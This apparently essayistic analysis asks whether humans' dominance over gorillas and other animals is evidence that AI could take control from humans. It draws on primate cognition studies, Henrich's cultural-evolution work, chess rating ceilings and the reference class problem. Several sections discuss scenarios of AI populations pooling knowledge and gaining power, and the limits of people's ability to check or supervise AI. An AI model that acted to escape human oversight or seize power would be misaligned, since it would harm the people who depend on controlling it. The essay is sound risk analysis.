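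### Bad support for a conclusion that may be true

Barnett and Brock criticize arguments that AI is dangerous, but neither shows that AI is safe. Barnett says that plenty could go wrong even in the future he expects, and that he isn't claiming AIs will be aligned by default. Brock asks for the missing steps between better software and human extinction, but doesn't prove that nobody could supply them.

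The critics are in effect claiming that the gorilla comparison has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose someone thought it 20% likely that greater capability normally brings power, and the gorilla comparison raised that to 43%. If the critics persuade them, they should return to 20% but go no lower. Going lower would require separate evidence, such as a reason to think that humans owe their power to something AI would lack.

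## Why humans dominate other animals, and whether the gap could recur

Whether human power comes from something AI would lack is a question about human evolution. If humans dominate other animals because each person is much cleverer than an ape, a machine much cleverer than a person would seem to put humans in the ape's position. If humans dominate for some other reason, the comparison with gorillas may fail, or it may hold for a reason its users rarely give.

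*Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review, covers theories of human evolution, including ones based on the spread of open grassland, long-distance running, and the mental demands of forming alliances and deceiving companions. Theories like these mostly explain how humans got large brains or an upright posture. AI gets its abilities differently, so what humans did with their brains afterwards matters more for comparisons with AI. The main candidate explanations for human dominance are individual intelligence, language, social learning (learning from others rather than alone), cooperation, and cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and adds to.

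Bostrom favoured individual brains as the explanation for human dominance, tracing ballistic missiles to small differences between human and ape brains. But people had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a missile, so brains can't be the whole explanation.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two competing explanations for humans' mental advantage over apes. The first is that a larger brain makes humans better at every kind of mental task, in which case young children should beat apes by about the same margin on all of them. The second is that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and use those skills to acquire most of their other abilities. In that case, children at some age should be far ahead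 of apes in social tasks but no better at dealing with objects.

The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, all from sanctuaries or care centres, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some tasks involved objects, such as keeping track of a hidden reward when its container moved, and others involved people, such as following someone's gaze.

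| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after seeing the solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

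Children and chimpanzees tied on physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high on social ones. The biggest difference was in copying a demonstrated solution, the skill that cumulative culture most obviously needs. The researchers concluded that the results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

They also acknowledged that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because children did better than apes on three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting. That ability would be closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

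Results from monkeys also give reason to doubt that the battery measures what separates species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys did about as well as apes. Either apes are no cleverer than monkeys in these respects, or the tasks are too coarse to show the difference, in which case they could also hide a difference between chimpanzees and children.

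The ages matter too, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their growing up ahead of them. A believer in general intelligence could argue that humans pull ahead later. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, agrees that people get much smarter between the ages of 2.5 and 25 and that apes don't, but he thinks people do so mostly by absorbing their culture. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because all children grow up in a culture.

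Even on the researchers' own interpretation, individual mental ability still matters, because copying a solution requires it and chimpanzees copy badly. The experiment mainly shows that young humans stand out for this ability, not for the general intelligence that "smarter than us" suggests.

### The chimpanzee that beat the students

Chimpanzees may seem to have one clear mental advantage over people. Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) described a test in which five numerals appeared on a touch screen and were then covered by white squares. The participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, did about equally well whether the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds or only 210, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students got worse as the time shortened,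 and Ayumu beat them in both speed and accuracy.

But Silberberg and Kearns (2009) pointed out that Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students hadn't practised at all. They found that people with practice could match him. Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, then trained two students, who did substantially better than Ayumu. The original claim still spread widely. In 2012, the blogger Jason Collins wrote a post called "Chimps 1, Humans 0", which he later withdrew (Collins, *Humans 1, Chimps 0*).

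Researchers still disagree about how far chimpanzees lag behind humans in working memory. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviewed the experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items in mind, give or take one, compared with about seven for adult humans. It put chimpanzees level with children of four or five. However, the figure of two originally came from how chimpanzees crack nuts, an indirect measure of memory. In another experiment, chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to avoid boxes they had already tried. The best remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*.

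Russell relied on the supposed chimpanzee advantage when he answered Kevin Kelly, and that example now looks weak. His point still holds, because other animals do beat people at particular mental tasks. Pigeons, for instance, can find their way home from more than 100 kilometres away.

If humans have more working memory than apes, that could partly explain human dominance, and AI could plausibly have much more still. Read and his colleagues think working memory underlies the complex abilities with which humans built their technology. But an experiment reported in *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* (Dunstone, Atkinson and colleagues, 2022) suggests that it isn't essential at every stage. Adults searched a grid for points after seeing someone else's attempt, while a second task tied up their working memory. Scores still rose when the researchers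 simulated passing the results down several generations. The task was simple and the participants had adult human brains, so the result is better evidence of how culture keeps going than of how it began.

Another proposal is that animals differ from humans in how they recognise and remember information, especially the order in which things happen. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, describe how such limits could constrain all later stages of thinking. Language would clearly suffer, since word order carries much of the meaning. If they are right, a small change in individual minds made language and culture possible, and the dispute between "brains" and "culture" is partly about which step in the same causal sequence to name.

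### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In 1860, Robert Burke and William Wills led the first European expedition across the interior of Australia. On the way back they ran out of food and became stranded at Cooper's Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people seemed to thrive. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, but Burke and Wills both died.

In *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Henrich (2016) uses the expedition to argue that human success doesn't come from intelligence. He says of the explorers that "no general intelligence bailed them out". Nardoo, a fern, is indigestible and toxic unless properly prepared, because it contains an enzyme that depletes vitamin B1. Local people ground, leached and heated it, and used a mussel shell as a spoon. The explorers had seen them processing it, but that wasn't enough. They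 also couldn't hunt effectively or make traps, spears or fish hooks, though any local adolescent could.

BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* also blames poor leadership, bad planning and misfortune. These explain how the party got stuck at the creek, but not why its members couldn't feed themselves there.

John Franklin's expedition to find the Northwest Passage, which set out in 1845, ended even worse. Ice trapped the ships in the Canadian Arctic, and Franklin died along with 128 officers and crew, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. People had lived in that region for thousands of years. In a review of Henrich's book, also called *The Secret of Our Success*, Kay (2018) remarks that most cats can outrun us and that our big brains are the obvious explanation for human achievements. Henrich offers Franklin's men as evidence that those brains aren't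 as clever as we suppose.

These stories are a kind of natural experiment, because the explorers and the local people belonged to the same species and differed mainly in what they had learned. Henrich finds the same pattern on a larger scale in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had some 24 kinds of tool. Across the strait, people in Victoria had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and bark canoes. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians gradually lost useful skills because too few people were learning from one another, though he acknowledges that they may never have had some of those skills.

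He and Michael Muthukrishna tested this explanation in the laboratory with 100 people arranged in ten "generations". Each person had to copy a picture using complicated image-editing software, then leave written advice for the next generation. Some people could learn from one predecessor and others from five. By the tenth generation, everyone who had learned from five was more skilled than everyone who had learned from one, a difference that did not require anyone to be cleverer.

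Culture can even work better when people don't rely on their own judgment. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Extensive leaching and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over years. A clever cook who skipped a step because the food tasted fine would slowly poison the family.

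Henrich is right that a clever individual without inherited knowledge isn't very powerful. But his cases can't show that intelligence is unimportant in the comparison between humans and apes, because every person in them had a human brain. A chimpanzee growing up among the Yandruwandha would almost certainly not have learned to make nardoo cakes. Human brains and culture both seem necessary, since Burke and Wills show that a human brain isn't enough on its own, and Herrmann's chimpanzees suggest that culture can't make up for having an ape's brain.

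Cooperation may have had to come before culture. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace culture to the way hunter-gatherers live. Their camps include many unrelated people, who cooperate, divide up the work and often move between camps. Migliano and Vinicius argue that skills such as teaching and faithful copying evolved as adaptations to this social life. On their account, an intelligent animal that lived alone would not have come to dominate other species.

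Anyone who accepts Henrich's account would expect humans to control gorillas even if individual cleverness brought little power. The fate of gorillas is therefore almost no evidence that individual cleverness brings power, since the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But human *groups*, with their inherited knowledge, are still far more capable than groups of gorillas, so the fate of gorillas remains some evidence that much more capable groups gain power.

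### Steps that can happen only once

The philosopher Magnus Vinding draws a more damaging conclusion from the same research in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), arguing that the great differences between humans and chimpanzees are steps from zero to one, which nobody can repeat.

One such step is symbolic language, which lets people think and communicate in complex concepts. Any educated person can learn about the history of life or the limits on space travel, which no chimpanzee can do. Physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve the predictions only slightly, a much smaller advance than going from no physics to physics. The other step is cumulative technology. Humans went from storing no knowledge outside their heads to having libraries and hard disks, and from using only the energy in their food to using hundreds of quintillions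 of joules a year. A machine could increase knowledge storage and energy use further, but humans already increase both every year.

Vinding adds that both steps unfolded over thousands of years, as people exchanged ideas and built on one another's tools, and not when human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. He therefore thinks the comparison with chimpanzees misleads people into expecting that one improved "brain" in one laboratory could suddenly leave everyone else behind.

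He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson said that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they "seem incapable of any abstract comprehension". Humans can think abstractly and know a lot about minds, so he expects them to understand a good deal even about much more capable minds. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point about a computer the size of the solar system. We could still calculate how much computing it could do in its star's lifetime, and we know that messages between such computers could travel no faster than light.

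The step from zero may not have been so clean. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argues that chimpanzees have a little cumulative culture, because groups in different places seem to have added local techniques for cracking nuts, extracting honey and catching termites to a shared repertoire. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that researchers infer this history from differences between groups and haven't watched it happen. If Boesch is right, humans became dominant by enormously increasing something that already existed, and Vinding can't dismiss AI's advantages by calling them "merely quantitative".

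Steps from zero to one are also much easier to recognise afterwards. An observer watching apes six million years ago would probably not have listed grammar among the things they lacked. Humans may lack something comparable now, and one possibility is the ability to copy a skill from one brain to another. A person who learns surgery can teach it, but each student needs years of practice. A developer can copy an AI system, with everything it has learned, as easily as any other file. Since the human advantage over apes lay largely in passing on what individuals learn, a better way of doing so is a reasonable candidate for the next big step.

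Hanson's remark also does not address the question the gorilla comparison raises, which is whether people could stop an AI. They could understand its general nature, and even its plans in outline, and still be unable to stop it, just as Burke and Wills understood that they were starving but could not save themselves.

### What chess ratings say about the size of the gap

Vinding also disputes the scale of intelligence on which the village idiot and Einstein are close together, with a vast range above them. He uses chess because it has a precise measure of skill, the Elo rating. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

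An early beginner at chess has a rating of about 300, a novice about 800 and an "Expert" at least 2,000. The highest rating any human has achieved is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated around 3,600. Carlsen is therefore 2,582 points above a beginner but only 718 below perfection, whereas on Yudkowsky's scale one would expect the opposite. Computers also took more than four decades to cross the human range, from beating a novice to beating the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by which time they had about a million times more computing power.

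The ceiling of 3,600 looks doubtful, because chess programs now have higher ratings. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, rated Stockfish 18 at 3,612 on a single processor in February 2026. The tenth-best program in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, from the same month, had a rating of 3,641. In May, CCRL (2026), another group of testers, rated the slightly older Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 for fast games.

Elo ratings only measure differences between players who compete in the same pool, and these programs play one another, not Carlsen. Their ratings therefore don't show that several of them play better than perfectly. The same program's rating can also differ by hundreds of points between lists. Stockfish 18 had 3,827 points in July on a list for a variant of chess with rearranged pieces (Banks, in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*), and 4,103 on a list for another variant (*The latest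 CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)*, 2026). The engine ratings neither refute nor support a ceiling of 3,600 on the human scale.

One way to get a figure near 3,600 is to measure the size of human players' errors at each rating and extend the trend to zero error. Doing this with games from 2006 to 2009 gave a rating of 3,571 for perfect play. But the players were rated between 2,200 and 2,700, so the estimate lies almost 900 points beyond the data. The fit also relied on a chess program of the time to identify errors, and today's programs would find mistakes that it missed.

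Another way to estimate the ceiling on chess ratings is to ask how often a top human could draw with a perfect player. Suppose someone rated 2,800 drew one game in 50 and lost the rest. They would score 1%, which corresponds to a rating difference of 798 points and a ceiling of about 3,600. If they drew only one game in 500, they would score 0.1%, and the ceiling would be about 4,000. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* attributes the same figure to Frederic Friedel, as an estimate of an essentially unbeatable machine's rating on the human scale.

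| Assumed ceiling | Lead over Carlsen's best rating | Carlsen's expected score | Beginner's distance to Carlsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 718 points | 1.6% | 2,582 points |
| 4,000 | 1,118 points | 0.16% | 2,582 points |

Vinding's main claim holds even with the higher ceiling, because the human range is still more than twice as wide as the space above it. At least for chess, this is evidence against the diagram that puts Einstein and the village idiot side by side.

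A ceiling on ability does little to reassure anyone worried about losing control. Even if perfect chess play has a rating of 3,600, the best human player in history would lose or draw practically every game against a perfect player. Carlsen could still follow the rules, discuss the machine's strategy and explain afterwards where the game went wrong. A gap can be small compared with the range of human ability and still be decisive, which is what the gorilla comparison requires.

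Vinding grants that chess is a limited game that doesn't reflect all relevant tasks, but it also differs from many of them in ways that favour his conclusion. Every chess position has a best possible result, and a weaker player can often hold a draw, so additional skill eventually stops helping. It isn't obvious that the best humans are as close to the limit in scientific research, persuasion or hacking. Both sides in chess also start with the same pieces and take turns, whereas an AI competing with people in the world might think faster, work in thousands of copies and choose where to compete.

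### What AI would inherit

The cultural explanation seems at first to make it less likely that machines could come to dominate humans. If humans rose to power through thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, a newly built machine, however clever, would seem to lack the knowledge it needed, as the explorers Burke and Wills did.

But AI doesn't start from nothing, because developers train language models on an enormous part of what humans have written down. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) trace human achievements in science and technology to the "communities of knowledge" that written language makes possible, and say that chatbots now contain all human knowledge "in some sense". An AI at Cooper's Creek might well be able to explain how to prepare nardoo, since the instructions are on the internet.

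AI could also be good at learning from many others, the part of the process that Henrich emphasises. A company can run many copies of one AI, collect what they learn and train the next version on it, so that every copy of that version has the knowledge at once. If large, well-connected populations made humans powerful, AI systems could gain power the same way, by forming a population larger and better connected than any human society. Someone who moves from the "big brains" explanation to the cultural one may therefore become more worried about AI.

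But writing leaves out much of what people know how to do with their hands, and Pothos and Widdows count the lack of a body among the main limitations of today's chatbots. A thousand copies of one model also share blind spots, so they may come up with fewer new ideas than a thousand different people.

More importantly, humans would still share a culture with AI. People can read what AI writes and use what it invents, at least for now, whereas gorillas can't read human books or use human tools. If the cultural explanation is right, a gap like the one between humans and apes would open between AI and humans only if AI accumulated knowledge that people couldn't follow, or that AI systems or their owners kept from them.

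### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a good test of whether people could keep up with AI, because they can check a proof that they couldn't have found. Suppose an AI proves a theorem that no human mathematician has been able to prove, and writes the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Such a proof could be far too long for anyone to read. Reading ten million lines at one a second, without sleeping, would take 116 days. But a computer could check them all, and mathematicians would need to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, to make sure the AI had proved the right thing.

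This result supports Hanson and Vinding because mathematicians could confirm a proof that no human had managed to find, whereas no chimpanzee has ever checked a human's work. Mathematicians also knew what the theorem meant before anyone had proved it. But a computer's certificate only shows that a theorem is true. Understanding why it is true takes longer, and if AI produced proofs fast enough, people might verify many more than they ever understood.

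Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, whoever wrote it and whatever their motives. No equivalent exists for a business strategy, a military plan or advice about whether the next AI system is safe. People can judge these only partly, and often only after acting on them. Being able to check an AI's proofs would therefore show that humans needn't be like goldfish, but it would give much less reason to think they could supervise an AI where power is at stake.

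### Which explanation makes the comparison strong

How much the comparison with gorillas supports depends on which explanation of human dominance is correct.

| Main cause of human dominance | Would AI have it? | The comparison is then |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence of individuals | Yes, by the definition of superintelligence | Strong |
| Cumulative culture and social learning | Yes, if AI systems learn from human knowledge and from one another | Strong for large populations of AIs, weak for a single isolated system |
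| Cooperation in large groups | Only if AIs cooperate with one another, and do so better than with people | Uncertain |
| Language and abstract thought, as a threshold | Yes, but humans have crossed it too | Weak |
| Hands, endurance or other features of the body | Not without robots | Irrelevant |

The evidence best supports the view that humans evolved minds unusually good at learning from others, and that groups of such minds accumulated knowledge no individual could have worked out. Bostrom's version, in which slightly better brains lead more or less directly to missiles, leaves out most of the steps in between. The comparison therefore gives little support to the fear that one brilliant program will take over soon after it is switched on, the scenario Vinding mainly wants to discredit.

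The human example gives more support to fears of a slower, less dramatic scenario, in which large numbers of AI systems start with what humans know, pool what they learn and add to it faster than people can. Vinding says his essay is not an argument for complacency about the risks of AI. His strongest point is that humans, unlike gorillas, can use language and abstract thought, which gives them ways to notice what is happening and respond that no other animal has had. We can't learn from gorillas how much those abilities would help against a more capable opponent, because gorillas never had them.

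## Which cases belong in the sample

Gorillas lost control of their future to a more capable species. Concluding from this that humans would *probably* lose control to AI requires knowing how often the more capable side wins, and the answer depends on which other cases one counts.

### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a sixty-year-old beekeeper in Scotland who smokes wants to know his chance of living to eighty. He belongs to the classes of Scottish men, smokers and beekeepers, and a different share of each class reaches eighty. Nothing about the man makes any of these classes the right one. A narrower class seems better, but nobody has good figures for Scottish beekeepers who smoke, and the narrowest class contains only him.

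The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide action, not only those that define probabilities as frequencies. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still needs a reason to hold one degree of belief rather than another. Hájek's partial solution is to make every probability relative to a condition. The beekeeper has one chance given that he smokes and another given that he is Scottish, but he has no chance independent of any condition. Hájek concedes that this leaves a practical problem, because the beekeeper still has to decide which number to act on.

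The problem is less serious for an insurer with thousands of customers. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for anyone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual. The arrival of superintelligence would be a single case, like the beekeeper's life.

Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find frequencies for AI anyway. One of his reference classes is species much more intelligent than those that came before, and one of his measures is the share of land they end up using. Humans use about half of the world's land, but the average for the class depends on which other species it includes. The average is 50% if humans are the only member, about 6% if the class includes all eight living species of great ape, and 0.11% if it includes all 450 or so species of primate.

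No real species matches these averages, since one primate took half the land and the others took almost none. Freitas-Groff also looked at governments, companies and past inventions, and his estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. He gave the species class the most weight and noted that the more people rely on what humans did to animals, the more they should worry about AI.

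### Elephants, mice and calculators

The simplest generalisation from the gorilla case is that the more intelligent side dominates. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not clearly dominated them in any sense. Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice makes the same point.

Both examples refute the generalisation as stated. But elephants want nothing that moths have, so the pair doesn't show which species would prevail in a conflict. Chimpanzees and leopards are a better test, because they meet often and leopards eat chimpanzees. According to *First report of a leopard (Panthera pardus)–bonobo (Pan paniscus) encounter*, researchers attributed almost 40% of adult deaths in some chimpanzee populations to leopards. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* also uses this pair, and its author knows of no pattern in which the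 smartest animal in an area controls it.

A comment under the post offers an explanation. People who worry about AI often have in mind games like chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but most conflicts between animals aren't like that. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk-Dove game to explain why rivals so often back down. Two animals want something worth *V*, and the loser of a serious fight suffers an injury that sets it back by *C*. If *C* is greater than *V*, the population settles with only a share *V*/*C* of animals willing to fight. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 10, that is one animal in five. Cleverness doesn't make a leopard's teeth less dangerous, so a clever animal will usually do better to keep away than to try to take over. Spears and guns changed this for humans by making fights with other animals much less dangerous for them.

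Richard Ngo's wording covers only the tasks that humans use to maintain control, so it excludes calculators, which are better than any human at arithmetic but don't control anyone. His wording also makes the generalisation less informative, because we would already expect species that are better at the tasks that bring control to tend to have it. It is still uncertain whether an AI that is better at science or programming would also be better at those tasks.

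### The threshold reply and what it costs

Defending the human case as the only one above a threshold of general cognition also answers these counterexamples, since no elephant or chimpanzee has reached that threshold. The forum post similarly concludes that a qualitative divide separates humans from other animals and that those on the smarter side win.

This fits the record, but people are drawing the line after seeing which species became dominant. One commenter on the post drew it at the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, another at shelter and food storage, and a third at the ability to remember a great deal and cooperate on a large scale. All three criteria separate humans from every other animal, so we can't tell from the record which is correct. One comment quotes the writer David Chapman, who wrote that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more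 powerful than chimpanzees". If he is right, a human brain wasn't enough to cross the threshold, as the cultural explanation of human dominance would predict.

The reply excludes the leopards and the moths, but it leaves a sample of one dominant species, which is too small to give a frequency.

A second problem with appealing to a threshold is that humans are above it too, so it gives no reason to expect AI to prevail over humans unless there is another threshold higher up. The post calls the existence of a higher threshold "a genuinely open question" and gives no reason to be, say, 90% confident of it. Vinding denies that such a step can happen twice.

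### Twelve pairs

To count fairly, we have to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on which side won. The biologists Martin and Ghalambor (2014) did this for body size in *When David Beats Goliath*. They collected records of 23,362 contests over food among vultures, hummingbirds and birds that follow army ants, and used only pairs of species with at least six contests that had a clear winner. The larger species won most of the contests in 201 of 246 pairs, or 82%.

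Even this result varies with the class of pairs compared. The smaller species was dominant in 7% of pairs from the same genus but 29% of pairs from different families. In another collection, *The outcomes of most aggressive interactions among closely related bird species*, the larger species was dominant in 87% of the one-sided match-ups and 67% of the most even ones. Size is a less reliable guide when the two sides are less alike, which is a reason to be cautious about extending any rule from animals to software.

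Intelligence is much harder to measure than weight, so a count of who prevails by intelligence can only be rough. The one below covers:

- the two pairs that critics of the comparison named
- chimpanzees with their main prey, their main predator and the other great ape that shares their forests
- humans with gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans
- humans with Neanderthals
- British explorers and settlers, or the states that succeeded them, with the three peoples whose technology Joseph Henrich discussed in his work on culture.

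To prevail here means to dominate the other side.

| Pair | More cognitively capable | Which side prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Elephants and moths | Elephants | Neither |
| Chimpanzees and mice | Chimpanzees | Neither |
| Chimpanzees and red colobus monkeys | Chimpanzees, probably | Contested: chimpanzees or neither |
| Chimpanzees and leopards | Chimpanzees | Leopards or neither |
| Chimpanzees and gorillas | Unknown | Contested: chimpanzees or neither |
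| Humans and gorillas | Humans | Humans |
| Humans and chimpanzees | Humans | Humans |
| Humans and orangutans | Humans | Humans |
| Humans and Neanderthals | Unknown | Contested: humans or neither |
| British settlers and Tasmanians | Neither; settlers had more technology | Settlers |
| British settlers and the Yandruwandha | Neither; settlers had more technology | Settlers, after the first explorers died |
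| The British, later Canada, and the Inuit | Neither; the newcomers had more technology | Contested: Canada or neither |

The entry for red colobus monkeys is contested because one species can kill another without dominating it. *Hunting Activity Among Naturalistically Housed Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) at the Fundació Mona* reports that chimpanzees hunt these monkeys more than any other prey at all the long-term study sites. But humans decide where gorillas live, and chimpanzees have no such control over the monkeys.

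Chimpanzees and gorillas mostly leave each other alone. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, describe nine encounters in a national park in Gabon between 2014 and 2018, all peaceful. In two of these, the apes fed in the same trees. In 2019, parties of 27 chimpanzees met groups of five and seven gorillas, and killed an infant each time. An observer who stopped in 2018 would have fairly confidently entered "neither" in the table. The chimpanzees also seem to have prevailed more through numbers than through intelligence.

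Neanderthals are a less straightforward case than Bostrom implied when he asked why the chimpanzees "or the Neanderthals" hadn't switched humanity off. Their brains were about as large as ours, and nobody can test how intelligent they were. Researchers still argue about whether they died out because of competition with modern humans, a changing climate or their own small numbers. Some also interbred with modern humans, and many people alive today carry some of their DNA.

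In the last three pairs both sides are human, and there is no reason to think that either was born cleverer. They differed in technology, numbers and resistance to disease. The result also depends on the date chosen. Burke and Wills died at Cooper's Creek and Franklin's men died in the Arctic, both places where local people lived well. Settlers later took the land around Cooper's Creek, and Canada came to govern that part of the Arctic. The Inuit entry is contested because the Inuit are now the majority in Nunavut, a territory with its own elected government.

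The next table shows the number of pairs in which the more capable side (for human groups, the side with more technology) prevailed. The lowest count treats every contested or unknown entry as a case in which that side did not prevail, and the highest treats them all as cases in which it did.

| Class | Pairs | Lowest count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All animal pairs, including humans | 9 | 3 (33%) | 6 (67%) |
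| Animal pairs without humans | 5 | 0 (0%) | 2 (40%) |
| Pairs of humans and another species | 4 | 3 (75%) | 4 (100%) |
| Human groups with unequal technology | 3 | 2 (67%) | 3 (100%) |

Someone can therefore get any figure from 0% to 100% by choosing which class of cases to count. Leaving out the elephants and the mice, which critics picked because they are counterexamples, raises the range for all animal pairs to between 43% and 86%. Drawing pairs at random from nature would lower it almost to zero, because most animals relate to each other as elephants do to moths.

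A high figure depends on having humans on the winning side. The pairs of human groups help somewhat, because they are the only pairs in which both sides are certainly above the threshold, as both AI and humans would be. David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, accepts that more technologically advanced groups tend to prevail over others within decades or centuries. But three cases with the British on one side are not a representative sample of human history. A sample of invasions would have included Ethiopia, which defeated Italy in 1896, and North Vietnam, which outlasted the United States.

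Klotz prefers to measure success by how long a lineage lasts. By that standard, horseshoe crabs, which have existed for over 450 million years, are far ahead of *Homo sapiens*, at about 300,000. This is a fair warning against treating human dominance as the natural measure of success, but it doesn't address whether a species can control how humans treat it. Drug companies now collect horseshoe crabs for their blood, and the crabs' long history doesn't help them prevent it.

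Studies of brain size and survival also reach different results for different groups of animals. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compared mammals that died out in roughly the last hundred thousand years with those that survived, and found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* looked at living species and found that larger brains were associated with a higher risk of extinction. Large-brained animals tend to breed slowly, and hunters and traders often target them.

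### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called it "reference class tennis" when each side of an argument keeps answering with its own reference class. In his example, Robin Hanson grouped AI with the beginnings of farming and industry and forecast another jump in the rate of economic growth. Another writer grouped AI with prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will look foolish.

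Yudkowsky accepted that frequencies work well for some questions. In one study, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they usually did. Asking them about their last few essays would have given a better forecast than asking about their plans. He compared this to drawing balls from a single barrel, because the new essay differs from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from one another.

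By this standard no class in the table is good enough for AI. Leopards, gorillas and Tasmanians differ, but all are creatures that grew up, needed food and could not copy themselves. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and to accept weak, vague predictions. This preference is consistent with his use of chimpanzees against Chollet, where he needed only a counterexample. But it counts against anyone who uses the gorillas as a first case for estimating a frequency.

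Freitas-Groff thinks the complaint about tennis is informative but not very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. The twelve pairs support his point about listing. They help much less in judging which class is plausible, because that depends on why humans became dominant, which a count of winners can't show.

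### Three apes, one dominant species

The table's three rows for gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans are not independent observations, because humans are the dominant side in all of them.

If *n* observations have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three apes would count as three observations with no correlation, one and a half with a correlation of 0.5, and one with a correlation of 1. The true correlation is probably close to 1. People in Borneo and people in Gabon gained power over their local apes separately, but they had the same kind of brain and, more recently, the same rifles and chainsaws.

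Under Laplace's rule of succession, three independent successes would give the next case a 4/5 probability of success, up from 2/3 after one. Adding tigers, whales and dodos would raise the uncorrected figure closer to 1.

Martin and Ghalambor had the same problem with their birds. Their 246 pairs contained only 145 species, and one species appeared in 18 pairs. They therefore ran the analysis again, allowing for repeated appearances by the same dominant species, to make sure that a few unusual birds weren't producing the result. They could do this because 99 different species were dominant in at least one pair, whereas the ape comparisons have only one dominant species, humans.

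Neanderthals are the closest we have to a second observation, but they don't obviously help. They lived in Europe and Asia for a very long time with large brains, stone tools and fire, but as far as anyone knows they never controlled the fate of the other large animals there. If they were above the threshold, the sample contains one success and one failure, and Laplace's rule gives 1/2, the same as with no cases. If they were below it, the threshold falls between two species similar enough to interbreed.

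### "But AI is different"

There are many classes and few grounds for choosing between them, so some people set them all aside, arguing that superintelligence would be unlike anything before it. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, argues that this protects the case for AI risk from any evidence. For example, someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, and suggests that people might be able to control AI too. The reply is that slaves had human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien.

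AgentMa says that such replies use three moves. They put superintelligence outside every sample, and they assume that enough intelligence will overcome any obstacle. They also leave the future system unspecified, so it can differ from a precedent in whatever way suits the person replying. AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%. AgentMa adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

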